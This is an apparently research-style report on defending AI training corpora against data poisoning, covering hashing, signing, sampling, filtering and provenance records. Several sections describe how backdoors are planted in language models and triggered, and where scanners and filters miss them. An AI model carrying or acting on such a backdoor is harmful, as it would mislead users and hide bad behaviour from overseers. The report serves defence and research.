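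For those who do use it, the guidance suggests relying on agreement between sources, as do Carlini and colleagues. A developer might accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so an attacker would have to alter many sites. This helps against a single vandalised page, but many copies of a claim may have the same origin. The Pravda network has hundreds of websites, easily enough to meet such a requirement. Biologists also mistook copies for independent sources when they used PC-3 cells to confirm a result from ALVA-31 cells, not knowing that the two lines were the same. Requiring agreement would also remove accurate information that only one specialist website had published.

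### Quarantine

Laboratories commonly quarantine a new culture until its test results arrive. A curator can likewise hold back new text to give others time to notice errors in it. Carlini and colleagues propose two ways of doing this for Wikipedia, whose predictable snapshots let an attacker time a false edit.

One defense is to copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. An attacker doesn't know when a particular article will be copied, and editors will have removed most false edits before the program reaches the page. The researchers estimate that editors take an average of 2.5 hours to detect vandalism. An edit that survives for 2.5 hours out of 24 has about a 10% chance of being copied, so they estimate that the change would protect 89.5% of articles.

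The estimate assumes the attacker doesn't use other accounts to put the false text back. It is probably also slightly too high. In the researchers' data, about a tenth of reversals took more than a day, and an edit that lasts that long gets into the snapshot regardless of the order. Some of the shorter-lived edits would be copied too.

The other proposal is to take the snapshot, hold it for a day, and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of edits reversed before release from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as much vandalism. If anyone's corrections were accepted, an attacker could use the waiting period to delete accurate text.

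These percentages cover only edits that somebody eventually reversed. Neither proposal would remove false edits that nobody noticed, and both would work less well for rarely visited articles and for languages with few editors. The researchers told Wikimedia about the weakness and the possible defences, but there is no sign that it has adopted either.

Waiting is less useful on the rest of the web, where few sites have people checking every change. A developer could still hold a crawl for a few months, fetch the pages again, and remove passages that had disappeared. This would catch spam that moderators had deleted and hacked pages that their owners had repaired. But it would leave anything an attacker had published on their own website, and it would discard some good text that had disappeared for ordinary reasons. The developer also couldn't check some pages, because their publishers had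 started blocking crawlers since the first visit.

### After the crawl

Curation changes or removes nearly every page, so even the hash of an authentic crawl won't match anything in the finished corpus. To connect the two, someone has to repeat the curation steps on the crawl and check whether the result has the same hash as the published corpus.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tested this approach on language models that volunteers and companies had compressed to run on ordinary computers. A developer's signature on the original model doesn't show whether a compressed version is faithful to it. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of compressed models. None recorded everything needed to repeat the compression, and the missing details included compiler settings that affect how a computer rounds numbers.

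They then tried to recreate eight files from four collections that had disclosed more than most. The published information wasn't enough to reproduce the main files. After they worked out two missing settings, seven of the eight matched the originals exactly on a common type of processor. A few undocumented settings can therefore make honest work impossible to verify.

Curation pipelines could have the same problem. A quality classifier may give a page slightly different scores on two computers, so a page close to the cut-off could pass on one and fail on the other. The two corpora would then have different hashes even though nobody had tampered with either. A hash tree would at least show that they differed only in a few borderline pages.

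A developer could also publish the hash of a clean corpus and train on something else. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that makes this harder. For every training step, the software adds a signed entry to a record, with codes for the batch of data and for the model's state before and after the step. It also repeats randomly chosen steps to confirm that the declared data produced the recorded change. An outsider can later check whether a particular text was in the training data.

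For a model with 2 billion parameters, this increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The largest models are far bigger, and the practical version assumes that the trainer can't tamper with a disguised program that produces the signatures. If both problems can be overcome, developers who discovered 250 poisoned documents could find out which existing models had been trained on them, although the record can't show that the documents are poisoned.

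### Hashes that nobody checks

Before Carlini and colleagues issued their warning, two of the ten datasets they studied, the face collections PubFig and FaceScrub, had cryptographic hashes of the images. The researchers looked at the six most popular download scripts for each and found that ten of the twelve ignored the hashes. One FaceScrub script checked them automatically, and one PubFig script came with a separate program for checking them.

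LAION-5B's hashes were computed from each image's web address and caption, so they would reveal a change to the caption but not to the image itself. Relying on them would be like checking the label on a flask without testing the cells inside.

After the warning, the maintainers of two Conceptual Captions datasets and four LAION datasets published hashes of the images themselves. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that had made about three quarters of the requests they recorded on their expired domains. Users still have to turn the option on. Three datasets published in 2023, Multimodal C4, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, had no hashes.

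Official advice now reflects the research. In its guidance, the NSA advises curators to attach a hash to every item and to fetch the items again periodically. It advises users to discard anything that doesn't match, which would have meant discarding 1.8 million images from Conceptual Captions. There appears to be no recent count of how many datasets follow the advice or how many users check the hashes.

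### Signed datasets

A published hash offers little protection if an attacker can break into the maintainer's website and replace both the dataset and the hash. A digital signature protects against this. The maintainer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker without the secret key can't produce a valid signature for the altered dataset.

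Signing has made more progress with finished models than with training data. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a list of the hashes of all a model's files. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it has published in its catalogue since March 2025. The OpenSSF, a foundation for the security of open-source software, reports that Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, has also built in model signing.

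This is a recent change. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that in 2023 publishers had signed only 0.1% of model updates on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and that fewer than a quarter of those signatures were valid. On Maven Central, a Java software registry that requires signatures, publishers had signed 97.1% of the files, but more than a quarter of the signatures failed verification, mostly because of missing or expired keys.

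For datasets, CoSAI says the same approach can work "once the software components are in place". Some of those components, including Sentry and the tree in *Poisoned Acoustics*, exist as research prototypes.

A valid signature shows who vouches for a dataset, but the user still has to decide whether to trust the signer. CoSAI suggests that users reduce their trust in anyone whose signed claims turn out to be false, which depends on someone discovering that they are false. The Chinese suppliers that sold HeLa as stomach cancer cells could have put valid signatures on their authentication reports.

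A dishonest or hacked maintainer could also sign two versions of a dataset and give the poisoned one only to selected users. Carlini and colleagues suggest publishing the hashes in a public log that nobody can change without being noticed, like the one that records websites' security certificates. Any user could then confirm they had received the same version as everyone else.

### Signed web pages

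If people who create web content signed it, a developer could check the signature before adding the content to a corpus. The closest system in use is Content Credentials, which attaches signed information to a media file about who made it, what tools they used and how they edited it. The NSA guidance recommends it for tracking the origin of data, but stresses that the information doesn't show whether the content is true.

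If publishers signed their text in a similar way, the signatures would help most with web addresses that change hands. A stranger who bought a lapsed domain wouldn't have the previous owner's key, so new text at the old address would fail the signature check. Crawlers would have to check signatures during the crawl, because extraction software alters the page and the signature would no longer match.

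Signing pages would offer less protection against planted comments and none against propaganda. If a newspaper's server automatically signed each page, the signature would also cover readers' comments, including any that an attacker had planted. To avoid this, the newspaper would have to sign its own text separately. A website in the Pravda network could sign every article it published, and the signatures would be genuine.

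## Can sampling the data or testing the model find what an identity test misses?

Hashes and signatures can't reveal corruption that was already in a corpus when its curator published it. Finding it requires examining the documents or testing a model trained on them. Reading a random sample is a good way to find widespread corruption, but a few hundred poisoned documents among hundreds of millions would almost certainly be missing from any sample a person could read. Tests on finished models can find some backdoors, mainly those with a short, fixed trigger.

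### How many documents would someone have to read?

Suppose a fraction p of the items in a collection are corrupt, and an inspector who never makes mistakes examines n of them at random. The chance of finding at least one corrupt item is

P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

For a 95% chance, the inspector needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

which is close to 3/p when p is small.

If 5% of cell lines are false, n is 59, and a large laboratory could test that many. In the earlier example of a corpus of 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, p is about one in a million and n is about 3.1 million documents. Checking them at three minutes each would take one person nearly 80 years of full-time work.

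The 3.1 million documents are about 1.2% of the corpus. This percentage depends only on the number of poisoned documents, so if the corpus were ten times larger and still held 250 of them, the inspector would have to read 31 million documents. An attack on a larger corpus doesn't seem to require more poisoned documents, so sampling becomes less useful as corpora grow.

A clean sample is also weak evidence that the whole corpus is clean. An inspector who reads 10,000 random documents and finds nothing can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.03% are poisoned, but this corpus could still contain about 78,000 poisoned documents. Sampling works much better for common problems. State-scripted or curated news overlapped with 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, so a random sample of 182 of those documents would have a 95% chance of including at least one with such overlap.

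A program could check every document, but it would make mistakes. Suppose it flags 99% of poisoned documents and 0.1% of good ones. It would flag about 248 poisoned documents and 260,000 good ones, and someone would have to separate them. False alarms would outnumber real finds unless the false-positive rate were about one in a million or lower. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) notes the same problem in the document collections that some chatbots search before answering.

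### Sampling where the risk is higher

Choosing items by source can reduce the sample needed to find a false one. In the DSMZ records, 6% of cell lines from primary sources were false by the end of the period, compared with 14–18% from secondary sources. For a 95% chance of finding a false line, a tester would need 49 lines from primary sources but only 16 to 20 from secondary sources.

The possible savings are much larger for a corpus. Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of crawled pages and report that Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. If those shares applied to the corpus of 260 million documents, and all 250 poisoned documents came from a single source, the samples would be as follows.

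| Where the poison is | Documents there | Sample for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the corpus | 260 million | 3.1 million |
| Pages with comments | 8.8 million | 105,000 |
| Wikipedia | 174,000 | 2,100 |

The comment share comes from unfiltered pages, so it may differ in a finished corpus. More importantly, the savings depend on guessing the source correctly, since an inspector who reads only Wikipedia articles will miss a comment planted on a travel blog.

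Someone poisoning a corpus can avoid the sources that inspectors favour, whereas cell lines don't react to being tested. A sensible plan would therefore take extra documents from risky sources, such as pages where people can comment without an account, while still drawing some at random from everywhere else and keeping the exact selection secret.

### Looking for attacks that have already happened

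Carlini and colleagues ran a more targeted search for image datasets poisoned through lapsed domains and found none. They looked for domains whose owner and images had both changed since the dataset's release, using public registration records to date each domain's last purchase.

For Conceptual Captions 3M, researchers checked every domain that hosted more than ten images. Comparing the images by appearance left one suspect, a domain showing adverts. Comparing cryptographic hashes added two more, but both were false alarms. Those domains still had the same owners, but their records had lapsed for a while and the websites had saved their images in a different form.

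LAION-400M was harder to check because its maintainers had kept embeddings of the original images but not the images themselves. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes to summarise what a picture shows. Carlini and colleagues counted an image as changed if its old and new embeddings had a similarity below 0.99, where 1 means identical. By August 2022, nine months after the release, 183 million images had changed, or about 45% of the dataset. Three quarters of all domains hosted at least one changed image. The few thousand domains that the researchers examined included the 700 with the most changes.

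The search found no attack, which is reasonable evidence against a large one of this kind on either dataset, but it could easily have missed a small one. Even if 3,000 randomly chosen domains had all been clean, up to 0.1% of the 4.2 million domains with changed images, or about 4,200, could have been malicious. An attacker's domains also need not be among the 700 with the most changes. In Carlini and colleagues' simulation, 1,000 poisoned images out of 400 million were enough to make a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. The search would also have missed a hacked website, because its owner stays the same.

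### What filters and rewriting catch

Filters examine every document, and they are good at catching poison that looks strange. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) ran a standard quality classifier on texts they had designed to plant a hidden response in a model. The texts were jumbles of unrelated words, and the classifier rated them all low quality. The random tokens in Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents would probably stand out too.

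Plausible falsehoods are hard to spot. In one of Graf and colleagues' simulations, a page scored almost 300 times the minimum for its topic even though it contained a chatty comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia. The classifier measures how closely a page resembles good training text, which has little to do with whether its claims are true. This fits their broader finding that planted comments got through about as often as ordinary ones.

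An anomaly detector looks for documents that differ from the rest, such as those whose wording a language model predicts poorly. But a corpus also contains parts catalogues, old poems and tables of measurements, which are unusual but harmless. A threshold loose enough to keep most of these would also let poisoned documents through.

Repetition across documents may be a better sign of poisoning than strangeness in any one of them, because one poisoned document is rarely enough for an attack to succeed. *Tracing Target Answers* describes a detector that looks for words that recur across documents and strongly influence a chatbot's answer. The detector is less sensitive when an attacker plants only a few documents. It also can't distinguish coordinated documents from ones that agree because they are correct. A similar test on a web corpus would have trouble distinguishing a propaganda network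 from newspapers that all printed the same agency report.

Having a language model rewrite web pages can remove poison that nobody has found, though in Graf and colleagues' test about two thirds of the plausible false claims survived. When the poison was a harmful answer attached to a trigger, the trigger rarely survived, but the answer did in 70.0% of documents. A model trained on such text might learn to give harmful answers without any trigger, which an ordinary safety test would be more likely to detect than behavior that needs one.

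Rewriting a page makes it harder to authenticate, because the new version no longer matches any earlier hash. A curator who keeps the original can still check it against its hash and compare the two versions to see what disappeared. Most of the missing material would be harmless clutter, so this comparison would also produce many false alarms.

### Searching the corpus and tracing an output

Once a curator knows what to look for, searching is far more efficient than sampling. A search index records which documents contain each word or phrase, so a curator can find every occurrence of a known trigger in a huge corpus within seconds. A curator who recognises the trigger in one poisoned document can probably find the other 249. Searching works less well when each document words a false claim differently.

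Outsiders can do this only if the developer has published the corpus or the means to rebuild it. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, describe how they made this possible for Apertus, the open Swiss models. They also list separate studies on indexing training data and on tracing a model's behaviour back to it.

Tracing means finding the documents responsible for a suspicious answer. The simplest method is to search the corpus for the answer's wording. A more elaborate method estimates how training on each document would have changed the model's parameters, and whether that change would make the answer more likely. This can identify documents that share no words with the answer, but it takes a lot of computation for hundreds of millions of documents.

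Searching the wording of training data may not be enough to find poisoned texts. In the *Winter Soldier* experiments, the model learned to give a secret response that appeared nowhere in its training data, so a search for the response would find nothing. Estimating the texts' effect on the model's parameters might work better, because the researchers had designed the poisoned texts to push the parameters in a particular direction.

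Protecting copyright can also make training data harder to trace. Apertus was not trained to predict about 2% of the tokens in its training text, so that it couldn't recite long passages. This worked even for passages repeated 128 times, so DFRLab's test for memorised articles would reveal little about Apertus's training data.

Any kind of tracing depends on someone noticing a bad answer, and a backdoor hides the bad answer until the trigger appears.

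### Testing the finished model

In 2020 IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research organisation, started TrojAI, a programme to look for backdoors in models. It assumed that an organisation had obtained a model from someone else and couldn't inspect the training data. The programme did not try to find poisoned documents in a corpus. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches.

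Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the testers had other models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to detect. STR testing also needs a reference profile for comparison, but no single reference shows what a clean model's parameters should be.

Trigger inversion starts from the bad behaviour and searches for an input that produces it. It needs much more computing power but was arguably the most successful method in TrojAI's competitions. The search is difficult for text because there are so many possible triggers. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion sequences of three tokens.

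Detectors that worked for images often failed for language. Some models also had "natural" trojans, weaknesses that nobody had planted, such as associating cows with grass. Finding a trigger therefore doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the data, just as extra alleles in an STR profile may come from unstable DNA rather than another person's cells. Reese and colleagues conclude that the size of large language models and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection methods obsolete.

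That verdict looks too sweeping for simple backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) introduced a scanner that exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples. These models often reproduce fragments of the examples when prompted with the markers that normally separate the turns of a conversation. The scanner collects the fragments, picks out recurring phrases and tests each one as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its answer unusually predictable. The scanner doesn't need the trigger's exact wording, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor.

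According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed answer, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen is too few to establish a low false-positive rate. If the true rate were 21%, a test of 13 clean models would still have a 5% chance of producing no false alarms. Even a 1% rate would be a problem for someone scanning a large public collection. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, the scanner would raise about ten false alarms for every backdoored model.

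The scanner works less well when the bad behaviour varies, as with insecure code, and it may fail when the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model whose backdoor responds to people who write obsessively about Harry Potter. One of the 512 texts the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which would not have activated the backdoor.

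A larger test gave similarly mixed results. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, released about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that a tester could inspect the model and knew what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but not the trigger. The simplest method worked best. It added about 24,000 tokens, one at a time, to roughly 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. More sophisticated searches, which used the model's internal calculations to construct a trigger, never found the right one.

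These results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers had put the planted trigger on the list. A real tester could try every token in the vocabulary but not every phrase. False triggers were also common. In one model, 97% of random tokens caused the bad behaviour, so causing it was no evidence that a token had been planted. In another case, the planted trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues removed most false triggers by also measuring how strongly each token disrupted the link between the prompt and the parameters involved in the normal behaviour. Planted triggers disrupted it much more than false ones did.

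None of this helps with a backdoor that has no trigger word. Hughes and colleagues trained models to be negative about Elon Musk whenever he came up. In the strongest version for each model, between 55% and 100% of the answers that discussed him were negative, and the tone of other answers hardly changed. To find the bias, a tester would first have to guess whom it targeted. Filters and rewriting also miss this kind of poison more often than any other.

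General ability scores barely changed in the backdoored models, but scores on a truthfulness test shifted by up to ten percentage points. A tester needs a matching clean model to detect such a shift, and someone who downloads a model from the internet rarely has one.

Hughes and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, usually with 10% of the examples poisoned. A test that finds those backdoors may still miss one planted by 250 documents in a pretraining corpus.

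Another option is to monitor the model while it is in use. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity scored above 99% at recognising when a planted backdoor was about to act, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Some needed no examples of the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports similar accuracy for triggers that switch a model from English to French or German. Such a detector might stop the harm, but the corrupted model would already be in use.

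### Planting markers on purpose

When an inspection finds nothing, either the corpus is clean or the method doesn't work. Biologists can check whether a method works with a positive control, a sample they know contains what they are looking for. Lin and colleagues' deliberate mixtures with 1% HeLa cells were controls of this kind. A curator could likewise plant harmless documents in a corpus and count how many the inspectors find.

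Anyone developing a detection method can test it on Apertus, whose developers planted texts in its training data. Fifty planted conversations contain a trigger for German replies and appeared only in the earlier stages of pretraining. The larger model then trained on about six trillion tokens of other text and went through post-training, so researchers can test whether a weak backdoor lasts. The developers also added documents about 100 invented events, repeating some of them 10, 100 or 1,000 times and holding others back for comparison.

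If a method found all 50 conversations, its true detection rate for similar documents would be at least 94%, with 95% confidence. Planted documents can also help estimate how many real poisoned documents remain. Suppose inspectors find 40 of 100 planted documents and 20 real poisoned ones. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the corpus contained about 50 real ones, and inspectors have missed about 30. But that assumption may fail, because an attacker may hide documents better than the curator did.

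*Winter Soldier* uses markers for a different purpose, to show that someone trained a model on a particular dataset. The dataset's owner chooses a secret prompt and response, both made of random tokens. The owner then takes a model similar to the one that might be trained on the data and calculates how its parameters would have to change for it to learn the response. A program constructs other texts that would push the parameters in nearly the same direction, and the owner scatters these through the dataset before publishing it, leaving out the secret prompt and response.

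To test a suspect model, the owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the response is among the model's most likely predictions. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the chance that a random token is among the top k is k/V. For the top 20 predictions and the 49,136 tokens used in the experiment, that is about one in 2,500. The chance that all L tokens of a response match is

(k/V)<sup>L</sup>

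which for five tokens is about one in 90 quadrillion.

Bouaziz and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, of which less than 0.005% came from the marker texts. Across four secrets, the probability of its answers arising by chance was about 10<sup>−55</sup>. The false-positive rate can be calculated directly because the owner picks the response at random, whereas establishing the rate for Microsoft's scanner requires a large set of clean models.

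A missing marker proves much less, because the quality classifier that flagged all of the marker texts would also have removed them from a normal corpus, and the model could still have trained on the rest of the dataset. The owner also has to know how the developer's model divides text into tokens, and the method can't protect a dataset that is already public.

Even a successful match establishes only provenance. The marker would still work if someone had added 250 poisoned documents to the dataset before training.

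## What should be recorded about a corpus, and what should a public register contain?

When someone finds a fault in a corpus, the next job is to work out which other datasets and models contain it and to warn the people using them. Both tasks depend on records that many dataset creators don't keep. Cell biologists have detailed guidance on what to record about a cell line and a register of false ones. Machine learning has several formats for describing a dataset but apparently no register of faulty ones, and people often keep using copies of datasets that their creators have withdrawn.

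### The record that belongs with a cell line

Ian Freshney, who later helped start the register of false cell lines, sat on the committee that wrote *UKCCCR Guidelines for the Use of Cell Lines in Cancer Research* (2000), advice from a British coordinating body for cancer research. Under the guidelines, a laboratory should record the donor's age and sex, the hospital and pathology numbers, where in the body the tissue came from, and evidence of consent. It should also record how it established the line, including the source and batch number of every growth medium, how often it has divided the culture, and any genetic modification. Finally, it should state the type of mycoplasma test it uses, how often staff run it, and the date of the last one.

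These written records can be wrong. Under the guidelines, laboratories should therefore also freeze a small piece of the original tissue, or some of the donor's blood or DNA, so that someone can later check whether the line came from that patient.

The name of the line can record part of its history. In the guidelines' example, MOG-G123-D4 stands for Medical Oncology Glasgow, glioma line 123, clone D4. A laboratory that receives a line must keep the original name and add a suffix for any new subline. The guidelines also advise relying less on a line's documented properties the more laboratories it has passed through.

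Journals ask for a shorter version. Weiskirchen and colleagues list what authors must now report to the *Journal of Cell Communication and Signaling*, including the line's official name and RRID, who supplied it, when the laboratory obtained it, and how staff tested it. The date matters because two stocks of the same line can diverge over time.

### What happens when the fields are optional

Public genome databases show how incomplete such records become when nobody enforces them. For *Comparative Analysis and Data Provenance for 1,113 Bacterial Genome Assemblies*, ATCC researchers examined all 2,701 bacterial genomes in NCBI's RefSeq database that were labeled as ATCC strains. The sequencing technology was missing or "unknown" for 1,088 of them (40%), and 1,174 (43%) had no usable assembly method. One entry listed the method as "several assembly pipelines, manual curation". The "assembly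 type" field contained only "na" in every record.

The link to the physical strain was weaker still. The researchers confirmed that 85 of the 584 institutions behind these genomes had obtained their strains directly from ATCC, but could not confirm this for the rest. One strain had 33 entries, each described both as genetically modified and as "assembled from type material", the label for a species' reference specimen.

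A sequence can be accurate even if its record has a missing field. When the researchers compared 303 complete public genomes with their own versions, the median genome differed by seven single letters and eight small insertions or deletions, which is very little in a genome of millions of letters. But a few differed by thousands. The genomes with the most structural differences were those deposited before 2010 without a named technology or method. Older sequencing machines were less accurate, so the missing records probably didn't cause the errors, but they make it harder to tell whether a difference comes from the strain, the machine or the software.

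ATCC couldn't supply the information missing from other people's records, so it started again from its own frozen stocks. By 2024 it had sequenced 3,938 microbes this way, according to *The ATCC genome portal*. Corpus curators usually can't go back to the original pages, so they have to record this information at the time of the crawl.

### The same fields for a corpus

The table pairs the fields of a cell line record with fields for a corpus record. The pairing is original to this report, and no existing standard sets out the fields this way.

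| Cell line record | Corpus record | What it lets someone check later |
|---|---|---|
| Donor, hospital number, site of tissue | Web address of each document and name of the crawl | Which documents came from a domain that changed hands |
| Date the laboratory obtained the line | Time of capture of each document | Whether the crawler copied a page while it was vandalised |
| Frozen piece of the original tissue | Archived page as the crawler received it | Whether an error was on the page or came from extraction |
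| Growth media, batch numbers, methods | Names, versions and settings of all software | Whether repeating the steps gives the same text |
| Cloning and genetic modification | Each filter, its threshold and how many documents it removed | Why a document is missing |
| Original name plus suffix | Parent datasets, with exact versions | Whether a fault in a parent has been inherited |
| STR profile | Hash of each document and of the whole | Whether two people have the same version |
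| Mycoplasma test and date | Inspections, with sample sizes and results | What an inspection could have missed |
| Accidents during culture | Known faults and the date of discovery | Which earlier users need a warning |

The first two rows are easy to fill in, because Common Crawl already stores the address and capture time with every page, and a curator only has to keep them. An address, a time and a hash take up roughly 200 bytes per document. For a corpus of 260 million documents, that comes to 52 gigabytes, or about 5% of the size of the text. Archiving the raw pages takes far more space, but a curator who started from Common Crawl can point to its copy instead.

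Software settings are easier to neglect, as Liu and Tsai found with compressed models. Nobody can reliably work out a filter's threshold from the finished corpus, though it may seem too trivial to write down.

The inspection row should record what the inspectors did, because "checked for poisoning" means almost nothing. An entry such as "two people read 10,000 random documents and found no problem" lets a later user work out how much the inspectors could have missed.

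### Existing ways to document a dataset

The best-known proposal is the datasheet, a set of questions that a dataset's creators answer in prose. Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced it in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). The questions cover why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it should be used for, and who maintains it. A good datasheet would answer many of the questions in the table, but only for the corpus as a whole, not for each document. Nobody independent has to check the answers. *Datasheets for Datasets* acknowledges that datasheets take extra work, and that creators will probably write them only if their organisations make doing so normal practice.

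Croissant, a format from the industry consortium MLCommons, makes part of this readable by software. A Croissant file describes a dataset's files, structure and licence in a standard vocabulary, and has a field for each file's hash. A program can confirm that a Croissant file is correctly formatted and that the hashes match, but not that the stated source is true. The format was part of dataset submissions to NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference, as NeurIPS's *DatasetsBenchmarks FAQ* shows. It has gained ground because large hosting sites can generate much of the file automatically, but the generated part contains only information the site already has, which seldom includes how the creators filtered the text.

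The volunteer researchers of the Data Provenance Initiative trace datasets back through their papers and parent datasets and record the sources and licences they find, rather than relying on creators' own descriptions. Their first audit covered more than 1,800 text datasets. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reports that 69% of these had an "unspecified" licence on Hugging Face. The initiative is the only one of the four schemes in which outsiders routinely do the checking. But an audit of licences and sources would not reveal that someone had altered a page, and it describes datasets only as they were on the day of the audit.

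A bill of materials lists the components of a product. Software companies use these lists to find which of their programs contain a newly discovered flaw, and the two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for datasets and models. A bill of materials for a model could name every dataset used to train it, which makes it the best fit for tracing an inherited fault. But developers can still leave the fields blank, or name a dataset without naming the datasets it was derived from.

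More documentation formats haven't yet produced complete records. *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* found that provenance was often unclear even in the conference's dataset track, whose authors have more reason than most to document their work. Longjohn and colleagues also describe documentation as scattered and unstandardised. One reason may be that standard fields don't ensure useful entries. The ATCC comparison found that depositors had filled many of RefSeq's standard fields with "na".

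### Datasets that outlive their withdrawal

In April 2019, two popular image collections for training recognition software disappeared from their creators' websites after an investigation raised concerns about privacy and consent. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M contained about 10 million pictures of 100,000 people, many of them not celebrities. Duke University's DukeMTMC consisted of surveillance video.

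Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, examined what happened next by reading about a fifth of the papers that cited either dataset or something built from it. In this sample, papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. If the sample is typical, the totals across all the citing papers would be about 270 and 365. Peng and colleagues regard their counts as minimums because they kept finding derivatives that weren't on their list and knew of no systematic way to find them all.

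| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Still on two file-sharing and archive sites | Not found anywhere |
| Derived datasets still available with original images | 5 | 2 |
| Collections of code offering models trained on it | 20 | None found |
| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |

Withdrawing DukeMTMC did little to stop its use. Of the two datasets, it had disappeared more completely but was used more. Most researchers who worked with it had never needed the original video, because a cropped version made for a related task was more popular. *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates* (2020), a blog post, cites a count of more than 135 papers that used DukeMTMC after its withdrawal, 116 of them through derived datasets.

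The terms of use were also often dropped when the data was reused. MS-Celeb-1M's licence allowed only non-commercial research, but only three of 21 code collections with models trained on it repeated the restriction. Some derivatives also gained respectability from the way they were used. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) reports that a group at Imperial College London offered a "cleaned" MS-Celeb-1M as training data for a 2019 conference workshop. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that others used the images to build new datasets for testing whether face recognition is fair.

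Users of withdrawn datasets had little chance of learning that they should stop using them. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021) compared six datasets that had been wholly or partly withdrawn. Three vanished from their websites with no explanation there. Microsoft told a newspaper that "the research challenge is over", and the lead creator of DukeMTMC apologised in Duke's student newspaper. Only the creators of Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures with offensive labels, asked people to stop using it and delete their copies. Tiny Images continued to circulate anyway, as did CIFAR-10, a widely used test set derived from it.

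This resembles the history of ALVA-31, which most later authors kept using after it was exposed as PC-3. But the reasons for withdrawal were different. Researchers who experiment on ALVA-31 draw a false conclusion about whose tumour they studied. Photographs taken without consent still show faces, so a researcher who knew that MS-Celeb-1M had been withdrawn could still get valid measurements from it. The face datasets show that copies survive, but not that researchers would ignore a warning that the data were wrong.

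A dataset of German bank customers is a closer parallel. Researchers have used it since 1994 to test programs that predict who will repay a loan. Longjohn and colleagues describe how Groemping, a statistician, tracked down the original publications and found that the documentation mixed up the categories of eight variables. For example, it described people who rented their homes as owners. Groemping published a corrected version in 2019, but the original has remained in wide use. CIFAR-10 also has a corrected version, which removes test pictures that appear in the training set, but Luccioni and colleagues report that researchers kept using the old one.

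Habit may not be the only reason researchers keep using a flawed dataset. A researcher who wants to compare a new method with twenty published scores needs the dataset used to compute those scores, including its errors. Biologists who repeat an old experiment have a similar reason to order the same false cell line.

### The withdrawal and repair of LAION-5B

The withdrawal of LAION-5B, the list of more than five billion image addresses with captions, was better managed. On 19 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset contained 1,008 working links to known or likely child sexual abuse material. LAION, the German nonprofit that publishes it, had filtered for such material and believed the filters had worked. It took the dataset down and asked users to delete their copies or remove the suspect links.

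To repair its dataset, LAION used hashes of about 16 million known illegal images and links from two child protection organisations, in Britain and Canada, and more hashes from Thiel (LAION 2024). It compared these with hashes of the images in the dataset and removed 2,236 matching links, without anyone having to open a link or look at an image. Many of the links were probably dead by then, so 2,236 is an upper limit on the working links to material those organisations knew about.

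LAION had those hashes only because Carlini and colleagues had warned it about poisoning in early 2023, but the hashes also helped with a purpose nobody had planned for.

The cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, came out in August 2024. People with an old copy don't have to download it all again. They can compare their list with the new one and delete any entries that are no longer there. LAION also removed about 65 million other entries that its filters had flagged as probably unsafe. The harmful links therefore make up only about one in 29,000 of the deletions, so the comparison doesn't work as a guide to illegal material.

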